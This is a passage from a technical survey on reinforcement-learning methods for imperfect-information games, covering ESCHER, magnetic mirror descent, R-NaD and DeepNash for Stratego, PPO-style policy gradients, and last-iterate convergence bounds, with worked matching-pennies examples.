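
Others have adopted parts of the method. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed uniform sampling to learn from single episodes with a different update rule, but keeps the importance weights. LocalOMD, from Fiegel and colleagues, needs an importance weight only for the current action, so weights no longer multiply over a sequence of moves. It runs mirror descent separately at each information set, with its own decreasing learning rate, and does not need an external value function. With a suitable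 sampling strategy it needs on the order of $d^3(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ episodes, close to the lower bound. The sampling error in its bound depends on the sum of the ratios between the learned and the sampling strategy, which balanced exploration also keeps small, whereas ESCHER's bound depends on the single worst information set. In tabular tests, LocalOMD did about as well as existing algorithms while making fewer updates, but Fiegel and colleagues did not test it with neural networks.

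In 2025, Xu and colleagues chose DREAM's corrected baselines for their own algorithm because they judged that ESCHER needs accurate values and therefore long training. They did not include ESCHER in their experiments, so they did not test this.

The most direct later test of ESCHER was unfavorable. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five large games and found ESCHER, run from its official code, "uniformly noncompetitive". In direct play, it lost to neural fictitious self-play in four of the five games, by 0.04 to 0.31 points per game where a win counts 1, and won by 0.02 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The researchers blame uniform sampling, which makes it hard to cover the episodes that matter. But they stopped every run after 10 million steps, and in preliminary runs all the algorithms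 were still improving at that point.

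## Regularized self-play and convergence without averaging (2021–2026)

The programs that did best in the tests where ESCHER performed badly store neither regrets nor an average strategy. Each trains a network by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy, and plays the network's final strategy.

### Averaging with networks

CFR's guarantee covers the average strategy, not the last iterate, which is the most recent strategy. With a table, computing the average requires one extra running total per action. A network has no such total, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their strategies. For example, the smallest possible network has a single parameter, which could be the log-odds of playing heads. A value of 4.6 means heads 99 percent of the time, and a value of 0 means heads half the time. The average of these two strategies plays heads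 74.5 percent of the time, but the average parameter, 2.3, gives 91 percent.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for avoiding regret-based methods. The first is that Deep CFR's imitation network adds errors and Single Deep CFR's store of past networks takes a lot of memory. Their own program updated its network 7.21 million times during training. The second is that importance weights can become very large in long games.

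### Why plain self-play cycles

Averaging would be unnecessary if the last strategy were close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 1/2$, and any pair $(x, y)$ has exploitability $|2x-1| + |2y-1|$.

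Suppose both players start from $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$ and shift probability towards their better action in very small steps, using the exponential rule behind Exp3 and mirror descent. Player 1 favors heads, so player 2 moves towards tails. By the time $y$ has fallen to 0.2, player 1 has moved to $x = 0.5$ and is still moving towards tails to match player 2. The strategies then pass through $(0.2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.8)$ and return to where they started. The path closes because the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays at 0.04. Exploitability keeps moving between 0.6 and 0.89, although the average over one lap is exactly the equilibrium.

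With finite step sizes, the path spirals outward. Near the equilibrium, each step at a learning rate of 0.2 increases the pair's distance from it by about 2 percent, so the distance doubles every 35 steps.

### Adding a penalty

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) changes the exponential rule in one place. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, give the new strategy at a decision as

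$$\sigma^{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \Big[\sigma^t(a)\;\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,q(a)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}.$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the opponent's current strategy, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the reference strategy (the "magnet"), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull toward $\rho$. The rule maximizes the expected payoff minus a penalty for distance from $\rho$ and another for distance from the current strategy. With $\alpha = 0$, it is the old exponential rule.

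In matching pennies with a uniform magnet and $\alpha = \eta = 0.2$, each step still turns the pair around the equilibrium, but now brings it 2 percent closer instead of 2 percent further away. Sokota and colleagues prove that, for games with one decision per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, if $\eta$ is at most $\alpha$, the distance to the penalized game's equilibrium (measured by relative entropy) shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \alpha\eta$ at every step. The distance halves within 18 steps when both are 0.2, and within 278 when both are 0.05. The theorem extends to sequential games if the program computes exact values and measures distance between whole strategies, layer by layer, much as IXOMD does.

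But the penalized game usually has a different equilibrium from the original game. The two coincide in matching pennies because the original equilibrium is uniform, like the magnet. In Kuhn poker, a player with the King who faces a bet earns 2 by calling and −1 by folding. With a uniform magnet, the player folds with probability $1/(1+e^{3/\alpha})$, which is 4.7 percent for $\alpha = 1$ and about three in ten million for $\alpha = 0.2$.

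For a single decision with a uniform magnet, the player's strategy maximizes expected payoff plus $\alpha$ times its entropy. Entropy lies between 0 and $\log A$ for $A$ actions, so no other strategy can earn more than $\alpha \log A$ extra. Shrinking $\alpha$ towards zero during training would remove this error, but the guaranteed speed of convergence depends on $\alpha\eta$, which is at most $\alpha^2$, so convergence would slow down as the error disappears.

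### Moving the reference strategy

The alternative is to keep $\alpha$ fixed and move the reference. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which Perolat and colleagues worked out in 2021, repeats three steps.

1. It changes the payoffs. Player $i$ now receives

$$u_i \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\sigma_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} \;+\; \alpha \log\frac{\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

The first logarithm penalizes the player for departing from its reference strategy, and the second adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, so the game remains zero-sum.

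2. Both players learn in the changed game by the exponential rule in infinitesimal steps, which biologists know as replicator dynamics. Their distance to the changed game's equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha\tau}$ after learning for time $\tau$.

3. That equilibrium becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using $\alpha = 0.2$ and a first reference far from equilibrium, in which both players show heads 99.9 percent of the time. At the end of the first stage, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.896 and player 2 with probability 0.263. The table lists the later stages.

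| Strategies after | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| Stage 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
| Stage 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.28 |
| Stage 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.05 |
| Stage 4 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.01 |

Once the reference is near the equilibrium, each further stage cuts the distance to about a fifth of its previous value, because the penalty for a small departure from a good reference is small. The penalty vanishes if the reference is an equilibrium. With $\alpha = 1$, learning within each stage is five times as fast, but each stage only cuts the distance to about 70 percent, so R-NaD needs more stages.

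The proof assumes exact values and stages that run to their fixed points. Under those assumptions, R-NaD reaches an equilibrium of the original game, whereas MMD is guaranteed to reach only an equilibrium of the penalized game, as Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer*. Sokota and colleagues also tried MMD with a magnet that trails slowly behind the current strategy. In their tests, this sometimes converged much faster than shrinking $\alpha$, but they did not prove that it converges.

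### DeepNash

Perolat and colleagues built DeepNash, a neural version of R-NaD, to play Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked. The game has about $10^{535}$ states, and a win can take hundreds of moves. Each player has about $10^{66}$ possible arrangements, compared with about a thousand possible private hands in hold'em.

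Multiplying importance weights over hundreds of moves would be unworkable, so DeepNash estimates values from episodes differently from outcome sampling. It still works backwards through each episode, but a network also estimates the position's value $v$ from only what the player to move can see. At each decision, the program corrects $v$ using what happened afterwards. Since the episode may come from a slightly older strategy, it multiplies the correction by the ratio of the current to the sampling probabilities of the moves involved, capped at 1. The cap stops the weights from growing with the length of the game, but introduces some bias wherever the ratio would have been higher.

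Leaving out the penalty terms, and taking the current strategy as the sampling strategy, the estimated value of an action is then

$$\hat q(a) = v + \frac{\hat v - v}{\sigma(a)} \;\text{ if the episode took } a, \qquad \hat q(a) = v \;\text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\hat v$ is the corrected value of the position that followed. This is the baseline formula of Schmid and colleagues with the same baseline for every action. The division by $\sigma(a)$, the probability of the one current move, is the main importance correction left. DeepNash has no arrival weight at all, because it does not use counterfactual values. It simply trains on each position as often as its episodes get there.

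DeepNash can learn without a simulator or access to the opponent's pieces. It needs the probabilities of both players' moves because each player's modified payoff includes the other's penalty. These probabilities are available in self-play.

Each training step used 768 episodes, so the whole run processed about 5.5 billion, counting repeats. The program changed its reference every 10,000 steps at first and every 100,000 later, blending gradually from the old one to the new one. A final phase removed moves with a probability below 3 percent, because the network's output format gives every move some chance, and an opponent who only moved pieces back and forth would eventually benefit from a rare blunder.

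DeepNash won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game, and won 42 of them. That put it third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. With only 50 matches, its 84 percent win rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the program clearly played at expert level.

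It is unknown how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because nobody can compute a best response in Stratego. Perolat and colleagues' statement that it converges to an approximate equilibrium is based on the theory for exact values and on its results against opponents who had little time to study it. DeepNash lost some games to a program that gambled by capturing pieces early with a high-ranking piece. As they note, an equilibrium player can also lose occasionally to a gambler, so these losses do not show whether DeepNash was close to equilibrium.

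### Magnetic mirror descent on sampled episodes

Sokota and colleagues began with small games and exact values, so they could measure exploitability. Their version of MMD for sequential games applies the update separately at each information set, using ordinary action values instead of counterfactual ones. No theorem covers this version, but it converged in all four games they tried. With a shrinking $\alpha$ or a moving magnet, its last iterate did about as well as CFR's average strategy or better. CFR+ remained the best choice in the tabular setting. In Leduc poker, the best exploitability that the 2021 form of R-NaD achieved was about 0.08, after 200,000 iterations, while MMD reached that level in fewer than 1,000.

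When MMD had to learn from single episodes, however, outcome sampling generally beat it over 30 runs in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a four-sided liar's dice and a tiny version of Dark Hex. Outcome sampling used an exploration rate of 0.6, and neither method used baselines. The setup was somewhat unfair to MMD, which sampled from its own strategy without exploring, so its importance weights had no upper limit. Sokota and colleagues expected that exploring with one player at a time, as outcome sampling does, would help MMD too, but did not test it. This is still the most direct comparison between the two methods.

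They also compared ways of estimating action values in matrix games taken from the board game Diplomacy. A running average of past payoffs generally did best, although it is biased while strategies change. The importance-weighted estimate with a baseline came second, and the same estimate without a baseline came last. The order was mostly the same with outcome sampling.

With a neural network, MMD becomes a small modification of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is a policy gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the network directly to make actions that turned out well more likely. Such a method can do without the division by $\sigma(a)$. The gradient of the expected payoff weights each action by its own probability, and the sampling of actions already supplies that weight:

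$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{adv}(a)\,\nabla\log\sigma(a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[\mathrm{adv}(a)\,\nabla\log\sigma(a)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{adv}(a)$ is the advantage of $a$. DeepNash leaves out the factor $\sigma(a)$ in its update, so that rare actions can recover quickly, and that is why it has to divide. PPO does use a ratio between the new and the old probability of the current action when it trains on the same episodes several times, but it limits that ratio.

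After 10 million training steps, the neural MMD had clearly lower approximate exploitability than neural fictitious self-play in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and in 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex, a game in which a player who tries to move onto an occupied cell loses the turn. Unmodified PPO did not reliably improve with training. The exploitability figures are lower bounds because they come from a second network trained to beat each strategy.

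### Are ordinary policy gradients enough?

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO's weak result came from poor tuning, not from a general failure of single-agent methods in games with hidden information, as many believed. Like MMD, PPO maximizes payoff, rewards randomness and limits the size of each update, but most people ran it with the small randomness bonus usual for single-agent problems.

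Rudolph and colleagues tested the idea on five games: Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, three-by-three Dark Hex, the "abrupt" versions of both, and liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, and a compact representation of strategies made it possible to compute exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds. On each game, they ran seven algorithms with 50 settings each and three random seeds, then reran each algorithm's best five settings with ten fresh seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

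The three generic policy gradient methods (PPO, a relative of PPO, and MMD) performed about equally well and better than the rest. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close in some cases but usually did worse. A method that keeps adding best responses to a growing population of strategies did poorly in most of the games, and ESCHER did poorly in all of them. Direct matches gave similar rankings.

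The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues is the best of its kind because of its exact measurements and scale, but its evidence about CFR-based learning has some gaps. ESCHER was the only CFR-based method, and nobody has run DREAM, ARMAC or the newer algorithms of Xu and colleagues on these five games. Four of the games are also closely related. The starting values for tuning were not quite neutral, because the policy gradient methods began from the randomness bonus that Sokota and colleagues had tuned for MMD on two of the games, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex, while the other algorithms mostly began from the defaults in their published code. Rudolph and colleagues had expected the other algorithms to lose, so they ask readers to check their tuning, and they state that their hypothesis is not yet established.

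In small games with sampled payoffs, however, outcome sampling beat MMD. In 2026, Holeček and Lisý still chose R-NaD over plain policy gradients because it has a convergence proof and reportedly needs less tuning.

Convergence guarantees for policy gradients have begun to appear. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one such method comes close to a penalized equilibrium in self-play. "Best-iterate" means that at least one strategy produced during training is close, which is weaker than a guarantee for the last one.

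### Noise that a perfect critic leaves behind

Policy gradient methods escape the product of importance weights, but not the noise of single episodes. PPO usually estimates the advantage of a move by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). A network, the critic, estimates the value $V$ of each position. GAE then adds up the surprises along the rest of the episode:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{adv}} = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big(r_k + V_{k+1} - V_k\big).$$

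Here $r_k$ is the reward at the $k$-th move from the decision in question, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later prediction errors.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show that this estimate remains noisy even with a perfect critic. Their example is again matching pennies, with player 2 choosing second but without seeing player 1's coin. At equilibrium player 2 shows heads half the time, so heads and tails are both worth 0 to player 1. Each episode still ends with +1 or −1, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimated advantage of heads is also +1 or −1, with a variance of 1 around its true value of 0. In a game without hidden information this noise fades as the players settle on definite best moves, but here it persists because equilibrium players must keep mixing.

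Setting $\lambda = 0$ would remove the noise, at the cost of trusting the critic completely. Fan and Farina instead train a critic that estimates $Q$, the value of each action in each position, and replace the surprise by

$$r_k + V_{k+1} - Q_k(a_k), \qquad V_{k+1} = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,Q_{k+1}(a).$$

In the example, $Q$ already gives +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so player 2's move no longer causes a prediction error and the estimated advantage is exactly 0 in every episode. With $\lambda = 1$, the method gives the correct gradient on average for any critic, and with a good enough critic its error is smaller than that of GAE with a perfect critic.

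Schmid and colleagues had found the same thing for outcome sampling in 2018, where baselines helped little unless they depended on the action. As with history baselines, the critic must see both players' private information during training, and the noise from the hidden history remains.

With this estimator, a PPO-style program had an exact exploitability more than 15 percent lower than tuned versions of PPO, MMD and a related method in medium-sized games. It also beat the previous best program for the card game Dou Dizhu after the same amount of training, and won on average against Slumbot, a strong no-limit hold'em program, without search during play. The 15 percent gain is modest compared with the improvement baselines brought to outcome sampling, probably because policy gradients already had much lower variance.

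### How fast the last iterate can converge

Without a critic or a shared program, each player sees only its own move and payoff. If both players run a low-regret algorithm such as Exp3 in a matrix game, where each player moves once, the exploitability of their average strategies falls as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Harder Path* that no algorithm can guarantee this rate for the strategies actually played, and that the best possible rate with high probability is $t^{-1/4}$.

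Their proof uses a small matrix game. Each entry is the probability that player 1, who picks the row, loses a point to player 2, who picks the column. The number $c$ is small, and the players are not told its sign.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − c | 1/3 + c |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 2's only optimal strategy is to pick each column half the time, whatever $c$ is. Player 1's optimal strategy is to pick row 1 with probability $1/(2-6c)$, which is 0.59 for $c = 0.05$ and 0.43 for $c = -0.05$. So player 1 has to learn the sign of $c$. But against an optimal player 2, both rows lose exactly half the time for every $c$, so player 1's results contain no information about $c$.

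If player 2 strays from the optimum and picks column 1 with probability $1/2 + s_t$ in round $t$, then row 1 loses with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{s_t}{3} - 2 s_t c.$$

Now the results depend on $c$, but only through the product $s_t c$. To detect the effect of $c$, player 1 needs enough rounds for the sum of $(s_t c)^2$ to reach a constant. Suppose the players guarantee that exploitability in round $t$ is at most about $t^{-r}$. Then $s_t$ can be no larger than that, and the sum over $T$ rounds is at most about $c^2\,T^{1-2r}$. Player 1 can therefore detect only values of $c$ above roughly $T^{r-1/2}$. An undetected $c$ adds to exploitability in proportion to its size, so the guarantee holds only if $T^{r-1/2}$ is at most $T^{-r}$, which means $r \le 1/4$.

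This limit does not apply to the average strategy, because only the average has to be near the optimum. Player 2 could pick column 1 in every odd round and column 2 in every even one. Its average is then half and half, while $s_t$ is always $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, so player 1 can detect any $c$ above about $T^{-1/2}$. The swings that keep the last iterate from converging in matching pennies are useful here, because they let each player learn how the other's columns differ.

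If the guarantee only has to hold in expectation, the best rate for the last iterate is $t^{-1/3}$, which lies between $t^{-1/2}$ for the average strategy and $t^{-1/4}$ for the last iterate with high probability. The rate in expectation is faster because player 2 can play badly in a few randomly chosen rounds. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about ten thousand rounds for the average strategy, a million for the last iterate in expectation and a hundred million for the last iterate with high probability.

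Fiegel and colleagues also gave two algorithms that reach the limit, each with drawbacks. In the first, both players learn in some rounds and play their current averages in the others, but they need a shared random number to choose the same rounds, and they still have to compute averages. The second requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Earlier methods had achieved a rate of only $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability.

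### The log-barrier algorithm

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed these restrictions. Each player runs mirror descent on importance-weighted losses with a penalty of the kind used in MMD. The penalty's strength falls roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ and the learning rate as $t^{-3/4}$. With high probability, exploitability stays below a constant multiple of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, in all rounds simultaneously.

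The essential change is that the algorithm measures distance between strategies with the log-barrier, $-\sum_a \log \sigma(a)$, instead of entropy. The log-barrier rises steeply as any probability nears zero. Suppose an action has probability 0.001 and a loss of 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. When the player tries the action, the importance-weighted loss is 1,000. The exponential rule multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-10}$, which reduces it to about 0.00000005 before normalizing, so one unlucky round nearly eliminates the action. The log-barrier rule divides the probability by $1 + 0.01$, which reduces it only to 0.00099. The importance weight cancels because the step for each action shrinks in proportion to its probability. This bounds the noise in every round, whereas entropy bounds it only on average.

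Fiegel and colleagues extend the algorithm to sequential games with perfect recall and prove the same rate there. They do not work out the constants, which they expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) obtains a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ for Markov games, where both players see the current state and move at the same time. The previous rate was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$. Zhang's proof assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded, whatever the players do.

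### Seeing the opponent's moves

The $t^{-1/4}$ limit depends on the players not seeing each other's moves. In the game with the unknown $c$, if player 1 sees the columns, they can record row 1's results against each column separately. Row 1 loses with probability $2/3 - c$ against column 1 and $1/3 + c$ against column 2, so every round in which player 1 plays row 1 gives information about $c$, even if player 2 plays perfectly.

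Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…*, turn this into an algorithm for matrix games whose last iterate converges as $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. The players estimate every entry of the payoff matrix, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, play the solution and repeat, doubling the number of rounds each time. To find out how exploitable a pair of strategies is, the players must try the best replies to it, which may be bad moves that a good last iterate should avoid. The simpler approach of mixing in uniformly random moves on a fixed schedule achieves only $t^{-1/4}$. In experiments on security games, their algorithm converged faster than this approach and faster than methods that don't use the opponent's moves. No one has yet proved a matching result for sequential games with hidden cards.

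A self-play program controls both players and sees every move, so the slower limit does not apply to DeepNash or the PPO-style methods. Holeček and Lisý argue that a program that learns a model of the game has to use both players' moves, because a learner that sees only its own moves cannot separate the rules from the opponent's habits. They tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever either player plays paper. A model that saw both moves learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model that saw only its own player's moves grew during training.

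Their program, NashDreamer, learns such a model from real episodes and then runs R-NaD or MMD on imagined ones. Across five benchmark games, it needed far fewer real episodes early in training than the same methods without a model. It has trouble with random events. In Leduc poker, part of the standard training objective can cause the model to stop recording which cards came up, and Holeček and Lisý do not solve this problem.
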